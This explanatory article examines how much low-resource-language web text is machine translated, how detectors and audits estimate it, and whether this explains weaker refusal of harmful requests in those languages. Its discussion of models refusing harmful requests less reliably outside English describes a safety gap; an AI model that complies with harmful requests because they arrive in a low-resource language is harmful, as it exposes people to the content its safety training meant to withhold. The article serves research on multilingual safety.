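# Machine-translated web text and uneven AI safety behaviour across languages

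## What are translated web text, low-resource languages and safety training?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do in a language from text on the web. In many smaller languages, much of that text was produced by translation software. Researchers have also found that models tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in those languages than in English. Poor-quality text might be the cause, but scarce text, limited safety training and badly made tests could each produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a few terms.

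### The two stages of training

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. Nobody marks the text as true, rude or dangerous. The model picks up grammar, vocabulary and facts by getting better at prediction, so its ability in Khmer is limited by the Khmer text it trains on and by what carries over from other languages.

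Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. Common Crawl counted 2.10 billion pages in its June 2026 scan. Filtered text from these archives is used to train the most widely used models, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions like it, and it treats harmful questions the same way as any others. In the second stage, instruction training shows the model requests paired with good answers, and safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

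One common recipe for safety training is direct preference optimization, which Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, apply to 12 European languages. Each training example has three parts: a request, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. For a harmful request the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer goes along with the request. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. (Some other recipes first train a separate model to score answers. This one skips that step.)

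Safety training can fail in two ways. A model may answer requests it should decline, or it may decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The share of harmful test requests that a model answers is its harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A model that refused everything would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero but would be useless, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal.

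Most languages have very little material for either stage. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) lists web collections of 18.5 trillion words for English, 570 million for Swahili and 71.7 million for Zulu. That is about 258,000 English words for every Zulu word.

Publicly available material for safety training is even scarcer. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving model safety. Of these, 113 are only in English and another 10 only in Chinese. One dataset covers 106 languages, but it was automatically translated from English. The other 143 cover 31 languages between them. Most of the datasets exist to test models, and only 6 consist of good example conversations made for training. Companies also have private data, so a commercial model may have had more safety training in Thai, for example,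 than the open datasets suggest, but there is little reason to expect much in Yoruba. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field centred on English and that the gap with other languages was growing.

### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text. Researchers usually measure this by the language's share of the pages in Common Crawl. The amount of each language in a given model's training data would be a better measure, but it is usually unavailable because developers' technical reports leave out detailed statistics on pretraining data, as *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) points out. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a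 language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) use the same cut-offs in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*.

The table lists the languages that Aziz and colleagues studied alongside some shares from one 2026 crawl. The shares come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages.

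| Tier | Share of crawled pages | Languages in Aziz and colleagues | Some shares in Burkert and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese | English 41.06%, German 5.98%, Polish 2.04% |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian | Korean 0.84%, Arabic 0.65%, Thai 0.37% |
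| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Khmer 0.009% |

In a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, English, at 41%, would account for about 860 million. Kinyarwanda, with some 13 million speakers and a share of 0.003%, would have about 63,000 pages, and Fijian, at 0.0001%, about 2,100. Even Tagalog, with roughly 80 million speakers, has a share of only 0.010%. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to how much of the Philippine internet is in English.

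Crawl share is a rough measure. Common Crawl identifies languages with a program that recognises 160 of them and reports shares by each page's main language, so any other language has no share. Burkert and colleagues warn that this method probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer. More importantly here, crawl share counts pages regardless of whether people or software wrote them. If software produced half of a language's pages, the language appears to have twice as many pages as people wrote in it.

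Definitions of "low-resource" vary between studies, sometimes widely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers on such languages, reports no consensus on the term. Most of the papers define it by a lack of data of some kind, but others use the number of speakers, the lack of basic software tools or a language's political standing. One influential scheme, from Joshi and colleagues' *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), sorts languages into six classes by how much raw text and how much labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task) they have. It measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages, but *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the amount of Common Crawl text would be a better guide. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026)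 uses absolute amounts, classing languages with fewer than 10 million Common Crawl tokens as "low/zero" and those with 10 million to a billion as "mid".

So the same language changes tier from one paper to the next. Aziz and colleagues class Amharic as low-resource, but it is "mid" by the token count. Arabic is in the medium tier by crawl share, while *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on language models outside English, lists it as high-resource. Krasnodębska and colleagues group Polish and Czech with the low-resource languages, although each has more than 1% of the crawl in Burkert and colleagues' figures, which would put them in the top tier with German. That study's results for "low-resource languages" therefore describe languages such as Polish, Slovak and Latvian, and may not hold for Yoruba.

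### Native text, machine translation and translationese

Native text is text that someone originally wrote in the language it appears in. Machine translation is translation by software, from early web services to today's language models. Translationese is the set of measurable traces that translation leaves in a text, even when the translation is accurate.

Suppose a German writes to a friend, *Ich drücke dir die Daumen für die Prüfung morgen*. Translated word for word, this is "I press you the thumbs for the exam tomorrow." Each English word is a defensible choice, but the sentence makes no sense in English because English speakers cross their fingers where Germans press their thumbs. A better program might produce "I am keeping my fingers crossed for you for the exam tomorrow." That is correct, but a person writing English from scratch would more likely write "Good luck tomorrow!", so a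 million pages of translations like the second one would give a slightly odd picture of how English speakers write to each other.

Translated text in small languages such as Zulu or Khmer usually borrows idioms and word order from English. Older translation systems often followed the structure of the source sentence closely. Kunz notes that language models translate more freely, though even their good output differs detectably from native text. Translated text also tends to have a plainer vocabulary, simpler sentences and a more conventional style, and to spell out things that a native writer would leave implicit.

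Translationese differs from mistranslation, which changes a sentence's meaning. If software translates the bank of a river as a place that lends money, a model trained on the result learns something false. A stiff but faithful sentence does less damage, if any. Professional human translators also produce translationese. According to *Lost in Translation*, the clean text that exists in low-resource languages often comes from Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings and the Bible. The Bible is a translation in all of these languages, so removing all the machine output would still leave some translated text.

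### Three places where translation gets in

Translation can affect a model, or a measurement of it, at three separate points. Discussions of "translated data" often run them together.

The web is the first. A site owner runs pages through translation software to reach more readers, the crawler collects the result, and the result ends up in the pretraining text. The developer did not ask for it and may not know that it is there. (Some developers also add translated text to pretraining deliberately, to fill out a thin language. That is at least a choice, and they can check the quality.)

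Translation also enters through the examples used for instruction and safety training. Few languages have large native collections of such examples, so developers commonly translate them. A few thousand examples is tiny compared with the millions or billions of words used in pretraining, but these examples teach refusal directly. Sometimes the translation happens earlier in the process. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the translation service DeepL to translate their harm categories and writing instructions from Polish into the other languages, then had language models write the requests and answers directly in each language. A Latvian refusal made this way is native text by the definition above, although no Latvian speaker wrote it.

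Finally, machine translation enters through the tests used to measure safety. To compare refusals across languages, researchers need the same harmful requests in each language, and the easy way to get them is to translate an English set. *MPO* (2025), a study of safety training in several languages, used Google Translate to translate 100 items from an English safety dataset and posed them to models. For their study of model behaviour, Yoo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the prompts and questions into 30 languages, and no human checked the translations. Translating the tests affects the results researchers see without changing the model.

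Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 60 of the same 100 in Khmer (the numbers are made up). Poorly translated Khmer web text might have left the model with a poor grasp of the language. Its safety training might have included only a few clumsy Khmer examples, or none. Or the test's translator might have made 30 of the requests harmless or meaningless, so the model did nothing wrong by not refusing them. All three explanations involve bad translation and produce the same score, but they need different remedies: filtering the pretraining text, writing better safety examples, or hiring a Khmer speaker to check the test.

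### The chain from translated text to weaker refusals

The claim that translated web text makes models less safe is a chain of three statements:

1. Software translated a large part of the web text in low-resource languages.
2. Because of that, a model that learns from this text is weaker in those languages.
3. Because the model is weaker, it refuses harmful requests less reliably.

The first claim can be checked by counting. The second depends on what the weaker model is compared with. If a developer removed every translated page, the model would have less text in the language, perhaps far less, and could easily turn out worse, even if translated text is not as good as native text. The claim is more plausible if the comparison is with a model trained on the same amount of native text, but for most low-resource languages that much native text does not exist.

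A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language such as Khmer for different reasons. It might not recognise that the request is harmful. It might also understand the request well enough but still not refuse, because it learned to refuse mostly from English examples. A model that is very bad at Khmer may try to answer but produce gibberish, which helps nobody do harm. Whether that counts as harmful compliance depends on how the researchers score answers.

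The possible causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur in the same languages. The languages with the highest share of translated text are likely to have the least text overall, the fewest safety examples and the worst translations in the tests. If refusals fell as the translated share rose, that would fit the proposed causal chain and every rival explanation equally well. A clean test would compare two models that differed only in the share of translated text in their pretraining data, with the same amount of text in the language, the same safety training and the same carefully checked prompts.

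## How much web text in low-resource languages is machine translated?

Machine-translated web pages are rarely labelled, so researchers have to estimate their share indirectly. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) made the main attempt in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages, found that the translations tend to be poor, and concluded that machine translation (MT) produced a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. Their conclusion is probably right for the languages they could measure. But the paper's best-known number, 57%, measures something else, and the paper gives no comparable share for the smallest languages.

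### Grouping sentences across languages

The data came from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that an earlier team mined from 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. The team used LASER, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even across languages, so a search for similar lists will match an English sentence with its likely Spanish translation. The search compares only the sentences, regardless of whether they came from the same website or which came first.

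ccMatrix holds 10.9 billion pairs, but a pair covers only two languages. To find out how widely each sentence had spread, Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups. Their program starts with the best-matching pairs and works down. If neither sentence belongs to a group yet, the two form a new one. If one already belongs to a group, the other joins it. If both do, the program skips the pair. So "hello" and "hola" form a group, and when the program reaches the pair "hello" and "olá", the Portuguese word makes it a group of three.

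The same sentence can occur in many pairs. Counting each sentence once left 7.9 billion, and removing near-duplicates (mostly the same sentence with different punctuation or capitalization) left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, arranged in 2.2 billion groups.

A sentence's multi-way parallelism is the number of languages in its group. It averages 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 in the ten with the least, so a typical translated sentence in one of the latter also exists in seven or eight other languages. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because two groups that start separately never merge, even if a later pair connects them.

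### What the 57% figure measures

Thompson and colleagues count the groups and sentences by group size:

| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% |
| Total | 2,188 | 6,379 | 100% |

Groups of three or more languages contain 1,895 + 1,004 + 745 = 3,644 million sentences. Divided by the total of 6,379 million, that is 57.1%. (As a share of groups it is only 37.5%, since a group of ten languages counts once as a group but contributes ten sentences.)

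So 57.1% is a share of the sentences that have a translation. The collection excludes sentences for which the mining found no translation, and it found one for only 9.4% of English sentences. Press reports have wrongly presented 57% as the share of the whole web that is machine translated. If English makes up about 41% of the web, as it did in the 2026 crawl that Burkert and colleagues used, about 90% of the sentences in other languages would need a translation for the overall figure to reach 57%. The mining found one for only 17.5% of French sentences. The figure also cannot describe text from today's chatbots, because the crawls ended more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

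The 57.1% also includes originals, since someone presumably wrote the first sentence in each group. If each of the 820 million larger groups still contains its original, the other 2,824 million sentences are translations, which is about 44% of the collection. Human translators produced some of these.

### The share in each language

To estimate the share of each language's web sentences that have a translation, Thompson and colleagues divided the number of distinct sentences with a translation by the number of distinct sentences in the crawls. This gave the 9.4% for English and 17.5% for French. Published ccMatrix totals covered only the 54 largest of the 90 languages, so the 36 smallest have no estimate. The paper gives the shares for the other 52 languages with totals only in a chart, and its text describes the share in lower-resource languages as "a large fraction".

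Even those 36 are relatively well served, because the 90 languages are among the most common on the web. Most of the world's languages are not on the list. Thompson and colleagues do not expect their finding to hold for languages that MT systems did not support, because nobody could have used MT to produce web pages in them. A language with very little web text can therefore have hardly any machine-translated text either. The worst-affected languages are likely to be those that MT systems support but in which few people publish online.

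### Does having a translation mean that software produced it?

The count includes both original sentences and their translations, so many of the English sentences in the 9.4% may be originals. In a small language, most of the counted sentences are probably translations. At most one sentence in a group of nine is the original, and few websites publish in Zulu first and then translate into eight other languages.

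Human translators also put some texts into many languages, most obviously the Bible. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of web text in almost 200 languages. In up to 25 of these languages, many of them African, biblical websites supply more than half of the documents. Almost any verse on those sites will have counterparts in dozens of languages. However, scripture does not seem to explain most of the large groups. When Thompson and colleagues had linguists label English sentences by topic, only 5.4% of those in groups of eight or more languages were about religion, and 4.8% were about law or government, another field with many professional translations. Those figures are averages over all the groups with an English sentence, so religion could make up a much larger share in any one small language.

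The main evidence for machine translation is that translation quality falls as groups include more languages. Thompson and colleagues scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions using CometQE, a program trained on human ratings that estimates translation quality by comparing a translation with its source sentence. The average score was 74.5 for groups of two languages, 72.7 for three or four, 70.4 for five to seven, and 68.3 for eight or more, a fall of 6.2 points. Scores fell in all eight directions, by between 3.3 points (Japanese to English) and 8.8 points (Chinese to English). Sentence length did not fully explain the drop. If large groups consisted mainly of Bibles and treaties, one would expect careful translations and higher scores.

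But the eight directions involve only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Thompson and colleagues sensibly chose them because CometQE is most reliable there, but the quality evidence therefore comes entirely from high-resource languages, while the conclusion is mostly about low-resource ones. CometQE may also be less accurate on ordinary web text than on the kind of text it was trained on. Loose matching could also explain the decline. Two sentences can end up in the same large group because both resemble a third, even if they are not quite translations of each other, and this would lower the scores whether people or machines did the translating.

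LASER's match scores count against that explanation, since they tend to be higher in large groups. However, LASER also scores MT higher than human translation. Given the same source sentence, it rated the output of five online translation systems as closer to the source than a professional translation, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat the high match scores as a further sign that the large groups were machine translated. The same tendency biases their estimate, because a mining tool that scores MT higher will find more of it and miss more human translations.

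More direct evidence comes from the team behind ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text. The team told Thompson and colleagues about a simple filter that removes pages produced by common translation plug-ins, which let a site owner easily offer a page in dozens of languages. In low-resource languages that popular MT systems support, the filter removed most of the translated text the team had collected. The team reported this in private correspondence and gave no figures, but the filter identifies the translation software itself, while the quality scores only suggest that such software was used.

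Other errors affect how many translations the mining finds. Common Crawl discovers pages by following links, and multilingual sites link their language versions to one another, so the crawler may pick up too many translated pages. Combining 32 snapshots should reduce this. But LASER misses more matches in lower-resource languages, and a machine-translated page whose English source has since disappeared has no match, so it looks like native text.

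Suppose 40 of every 100 sentences in some language have a match (the numbers are made up). If 4 of them are originals and 6 are Bible verses or other human translations, 30 are machine-translated. If the mining also missed 15 machine-translated sentences, the total is 45. The share of sentences that were machine-translated can therefore be higher or lower than the share with a match. Still, the whole pattern (many translations, into many languages, of poor quality) is hard to explain without a great deal of machine translation.

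### What gets translated

The web pages that reach small languages through machine translation are not representative of the web. Thompson and colleagues grouped sentences with their translations and found that sentences in larger groups are shorter. English sentences average 103.7 characters in groups of two languages and 59.9 in groups of eight or more, and the same pattern holds for German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Sentences in larger groups are also blander, in that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, predicted English sentences in large groups more easily than sentences of similar length in small ones.

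Topics also vary with the number of languages a sentence appears in. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 randomly chosen English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. Business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, news from 12.2% to 9.5%, and books, arts and entertainment from 8.0% to 5.4%.

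"Conversation and opinion" is a loose category, which may exaggerate the change. The guidelines given to the linguists put both a line of fiction about a warrior and an angry forum post in it. A linguist who sees a sentence of five to ten words without the surrounding page can easily choose this category for lack of other clues. Sentences in large groups are shorter, so this may happen to them more often.

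Thompson and colleagues took 100 conversation-and-opinion sentences from large groups and searched the web for their sources. The vast majority came from articles that needed little expertise or effort to write, such as advice on being taken more seriously at work, six tips for new boat owners, or a piece on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation. Their explanation is that someone produces a low-effort article in English to earn advertising money, then has software translate it into many languages to earn more. This fits what they found, but they inferred the motive, and the sample covers one topic in one language. They say further work is needed to know whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

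If they are right, better translation software will solve only part of the problem. The crawls contain years of output from older systems, which make more mistakes than newer ones. But even a perfect Zulu translation of six tips for new boat owners is an article that few Zulu speakers would have written, and many such articles would reduce the share of Zulu web text about local news and politics.

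### Newer crawls and what native speakers find in them

The latest crawl in the study dates from February 2020, and no published study appears to have repeated the measurement on later crawls. Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection that would have allowed it. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) have since described a possible starting point in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. They matched sentences in 50 languages with English, then linked those languages to one another through the shared English sentences. Most of the collection's Common Crawl material dates from between 2014 and 2022. But the team had already removed pages whose HTML showed signs of MT, so a count based on this collection would be too low.

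The share has probably grown since 2020, because MT has become better and cheaper and supports more languages. However, since 2017 Common Crawl has prioritised sites that are well connected to the rest of the web, which helps it avoid spam and might exclude mass-translated advertising pages.

For newer crawls, the nearest substitute for a count is to have speakers of a language read a sample. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022) did this for 205 language-specific collections from five public datasets, some with text in one language and others with sentence pairs in two. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text. The audit mainly covered more basic failures, such as text in the wrong language or strings that were not language at all, and did not estimate how much of the text was machine translated.

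Burchell and colleagues had speakers of 22 languages read 200 documents per language, half from crawls from 2012–2014 and half from 2017–2020. The readers marked about 10% of the documents as unnatural on average, and up to 30% for some languages. Unnatural text was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl material as in the rest, which the team attributes to a change in how the crawler chooses sites.

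Oepen and colleagues repeated the exercise for the next version of the collection, which includes crawls up to 2025. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents each. "Unnatural" covered very obvious MT, but also lists of words meant to attract search engines and pages made up mostly of standard wording. The results are ranges that should contain the true percentage, allowing for sampling error:

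| Language | Unnatural text | Text in the wrong language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 24–30% | 0–1% |
| Japanese | 13–23% | 0–1% |
| French | 10–21% | 0–1% |
| German | 5–13% | 0–1% |
| Hindi | 1–6% | 0–4% |
| English | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Yoruba | 0–5% | 4–11% |
| Asturian | 2–8% | 19–31% |
| Bosnian | 3–8% | 66–75% |

The audit can't really test Thompson and colleagues' claim, although its results look awkward for it. If MT dominated low-resource languages in this collection and readers could spot it, Yoruba should be near the top. Instead, it is at the bottom with English, while Czech, which has a large web of its own, has the highest range in the audit. But readers disagreed widely about what counts as unnatural. One Czech reader marked 34% of the documents and another marked 1%. Fluent MT would also pass as natural. The readers saw only text that had survived several rounds of filtering,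 whereas Thompson and colleagues worked with a much less filtered crawl. Yoruba is also only one language, and most of the others are European because the teams relied on the readers they had.

Estimates of how much of a language's text is translated also depend on correctly identifying which text is in that language. As the last column shows, the collection's "Bosnian" text was mostly Serbian, because the language-identification program had no category for Serbian in the Latin alphabet. Thompson and colleagues also relied on software to identify languages, and such software makes more mistakes with small languages.

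Software could in principle replace readers in identifying machine-translated text, but Burchell and colleagues say that machine-generated text is still hard to detect and that they removed only some of it. After they had deleted pages with telltale HTML, a classifier still labelled 3.3% of the English documents as machine translated. English has more native text than any other language, so the share in smaller languages could well be higher. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) examines how reliable such detectors are in low-resource languages.

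The share of MT on the web may also differ from the share in a model's training data, because some developers deliberately add translated text. Oepen and colleagues, for instance, machine-translated high-quality English documents to create extra training text for underrepresented languages.

### Wikipedia in small languages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the English web, but in some small languages it is one of the largest sources of text. In the earlier HPLT collection, it supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. Oepen and colleagues removed duplicates more thoroughly in their version, which cut the number of such languages to seven.

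Volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedia editions told *MIT Technology Review* that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to its September 2025 investigation, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The volunteers may overestimate the share because they spend time cleaning up bad translations, or their estimates may be good because they know the editions well. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. The share of all text that was machine-translated may be lower, because a page with one machine-translated paragraph counts the same as a page that is entirely machine-translated.

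The article opens with Kenneth Wehr, who took over management of the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, a blog post that retells the case, people who did not speak Greenlandic had used translation tools to fill much of the edition. Many pages looked like Greenlandic to an outsider but were unreadable or wrong.

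On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The nonsense had come first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator had been deleting it, but had no community to take over the work. The committee judged that the edition risked harming the language and said any remaining content should move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial versions of new editions.

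Thompson and colleagues limited their finding to languages that MT supports, and Greenlandic also shows how that group can grow. Once a translation service adds a language, machine-translated websites can appear in it, and the first translations are likely to be poor because there is so little text to learn from. *MIT Technology Review* and Eurac Research both warn of a loop in which poor translations become training text for the next translation system, which produces more poor translations. This is plausible for a language in which Wikipedia is a large part of the available text, but nobody has measured the effect in Greenlandic by comparing a translation system trained on those Wikipedia articles with one trained without them.

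Better translation software makes different kinds of mistakes. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reported that by March 2026, Wikipedia editors had restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some of the translated articles had swapped sources or added sentences with no source, and others contained paragraphs based on unrelated material. An invented sentence in a fluent article is harder to notice than broken Greenlandic, which a reader can spot at a glance, because someone has to compare the article with the original. The HPLT readers, who were looking for very obvious machine translation, would probably have missed it.

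## Can machine-translated text be detected and filtered out?

Software can often tell machine translation from human translation if it has several sentences to work with and has been trained on output from the same translation system. Text from a web crawl may not meet these conditions, so a site's address or code can be better evidence than its text. In some small languages, filtering out machine-translated text would remove much of the corpus.

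### Judging a passage by its text

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen) tests detectors in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. Each detector classifies a translated passage as human or machine translated, using only its wording. Without the source text, it cannot check for mistranslations.

Many Swahili pages are not translations, and someone building a corpus wants to know which pages Swahili speakers wrote. But the only human-written text in these tests is human translation, so the results don't show how often a detector would mistake a news article originally written in Swahili for machine output.

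The classifier that Burchell and colleagues used comes closer. It learned from web pages that people had sorted by type, with "machine translated" as one type alongside others such as news and opinion. It also gives a certainty for each label, so users can choose their own cut-off. (The 3.3% of English documents it labelled as machine translated depends on a cut-off of 0.4.)

For the English and Spanish detectors, Yemanberhan and colleagues collected 60,000 human-translated sentences of EU legislation per language and 60,000 machine translations from four freely available systems. For Swahili and Afrikaans, they had only 3,000 training examples per language, from the translation benchmark FLORES+. They tested the detectors on similar text and on other kinds, such as medical text and conversational sentences.

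They also tested three commercial language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on the same task without training them for it. In Swahili and Afrikaans, these models recognised 73% to 83% of the human translations but only 14% to 46% of the machine translations. The higher scores on human translations are weak evidence of skill, because a model that always answered "human" would score 100% on them. On the Swahili benchmark, GPT-5 labelled 25% of the human translations as machine-made but only 14% of the machine translations, so reversing its answers would have improved them.

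The models did better in Spanish, detecting 56% to 60% of machine translations, but adding six labelled examples to the prompt cut that to between 25% and 41%. All three models date from 2025. Newer models may be better at detecting machine translations, but the translations would also be better.

The trained classifiers, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, are much smaller language models. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on human translations and their accuracy on machine translations. Guessing would score 50%. A passage is up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences.

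| Test text | mDeBERTa, sentence | mDeBERTa, passage | XLM-R, sentence | XLM-R, passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, EU law (as in training) | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversational | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, EU law (as in training) | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ (as in training) | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
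| Afrikaans, conversational | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ (as in training) | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili, conversational | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

Machine translation often can't be detected reliably from a single sentence. On English medical sentences, both classifiers caught 69% of the machine translations but also flagged about two-thirds of the human ones, so a filter built on them would delete sentences almost at random.

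Classifiers did better on longer passages in 17 of the 18 comparisons, perhaps because some traces of translation only show across sentences. However, the systems appear to have translated the machine passages one sentence at a time. A classifier could partly be detecting lost connections between sentences, and a system that translates whole pages would be more likely to preserve those connections.

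The English and Spanish tests also included translations by the three commercial models, whose output the classifiers had not trained on. In every comparison, the classifiers caught 6 to 12 percentage points less of this output than of translations from systems they had trained on. On passages of English EU law, for example, mDeBERTa caught 94% of translations from familiar systems and 85% from unfamiliar ones. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests included no unfamiliar systems, so the 97% for Afrikaans was measured on familiar text from familiar systems. A real crawl contains the output of many systems, old and new, that no detector has trained on.

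### Why good translations are harder to catch

A detector without access to the original text has to rely on traces of translation, such as odd word choices, and better translations contain fewer of them. If software produces exactly the sentence a person would have written, no detector can tell the two apart from the text.

Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the machine translations into three quality bands, using a program that compares each one with its source and a human translation. With examples in the prompt, the commercial models detected 45% or 46% of the worst translations and 15% to 17% of the best. On passages, mDeBERTa detected 88% of the worst and 55% of the best, but XLM-R detected 82% and 83%, so at least some traces of machine translation seem to have little to do with quality as that program measures it.

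This makes it risky to estimate today's translated share by running a detector over a crawl. As translation improves, many detectors will miss more translated text, so a falling count could mean that translation has improved rather than that there is less of it. A detector's error rates also vary with the kind of text.

Suppose mDeBERTa flags a hypothetical 42% of the passages in a Swahili crawl as machine-translated. If it flags a share m of machine translations and a share h of human text, the true machine-translated share is (0.42 − h) / (m − h). On the Swahili benchmark, m was 74.8% and h was 28.8%, which gives a true share of 29%. On conversational Swahili, m was 63.8% and h was 39.8%, which gives 9%. Nobody knows which pair of rates better fits a crawl, and both values of h were measured on human translations, not text originally written in Swahili.

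### Other signals

Another way to judge the text itself is round-trip translation, in which software translates a passage into another language and back, then compares the result with the original. Machine-translated text tends to change less, because it already uses the kind of wording such systems produce. The method needs a working translation system for the language and two translations of every passage, which takes a lot of computation for a whole crawl. Where the available software is poor, it may garble human and machine text alike. Researchers have mostly tested the method on high-resource languages. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (2019) includes an experiment labelled "low-resource", but it uses Japanese, which is usually considered a high-resource language.

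Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering by multi-way parallelism, the number of languages in which a sentence's translations appear. This can catch fluent translations, since it doesn't depend on how well the text reads. But it requires a large crawl in many languages and software that can match sentences in the small language with their translations. It misses pages translated only into Swahili, or whose source is no longer online. It would also remove the Bible and other texts that people have translated widely, unless whoever builds the dataset makes an exception.

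The code that translation plug-ins leave in a page is stronger evidence, whatever the quality of the translation. However, a dataset builder who starts with extracted text does not have this code, and a translation pasted into a page by hand, as people can do on Wikipedia, does not leave any. Site owners occasionally disclose the translation. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the largest single source of text in C4, a widely used English training collection, was Google's patent site, where Google states that it machine-translates foreign patents into English.

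Web addresses can also help detect machine-translated text. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, examined all 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl. They looked for a Yiddish language code in the address, such as "yi." at the start, which often marks one of many automatic editions of a site. A real Yiddish newspaper can also have such an address, so they counted each site's language editions as well. In samples of 50 sites, the suspected translation sites averaged 25 editions, compared with fewer than one for the native sites.

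One study found that 42.2% of the pages it examined came from known Yiddish sources and at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translated. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script, and the rest were hard to classify. Excluding the Hebrew pages, suspected machine translation makes up 38% of the remainder, one of the few direct estimates for a low-resource language.

The estimate is probably sound for Yiddish. Most of the suspected sites were content farms or were about gambling, games or pornography, and most native speakers today belong to strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are unlikely to publish such sites. The vocabulary also supports the estimate, since words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the content words on native pages and 3.6% on the suspected ones. Neither check would carry over easily to Swahili, in which native speakers could well have written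 a gambling site.

### What is left after filtering

Removing the Hebrew and the suspected translations would shrink the Yiddish collection by 52%. Katz and colleagues instead built a new collection of 915 million words, 723 million of them from more than 12,000 scanned books. They then continued training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on this text and some English. Its average score on 14 Yiddish tests rose from 56.8 to 62.6.

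That doesn't show that removing machine translation helped. The original Llama did not get this extra training, so the improvement could come from more Yiddish, better Yiddish or both. To tell which, the team would have needed to train another copy of the original Llama on the same amount of unfiltered Yiddish. Also, few small languages have 12,000 scanned books to draw on.

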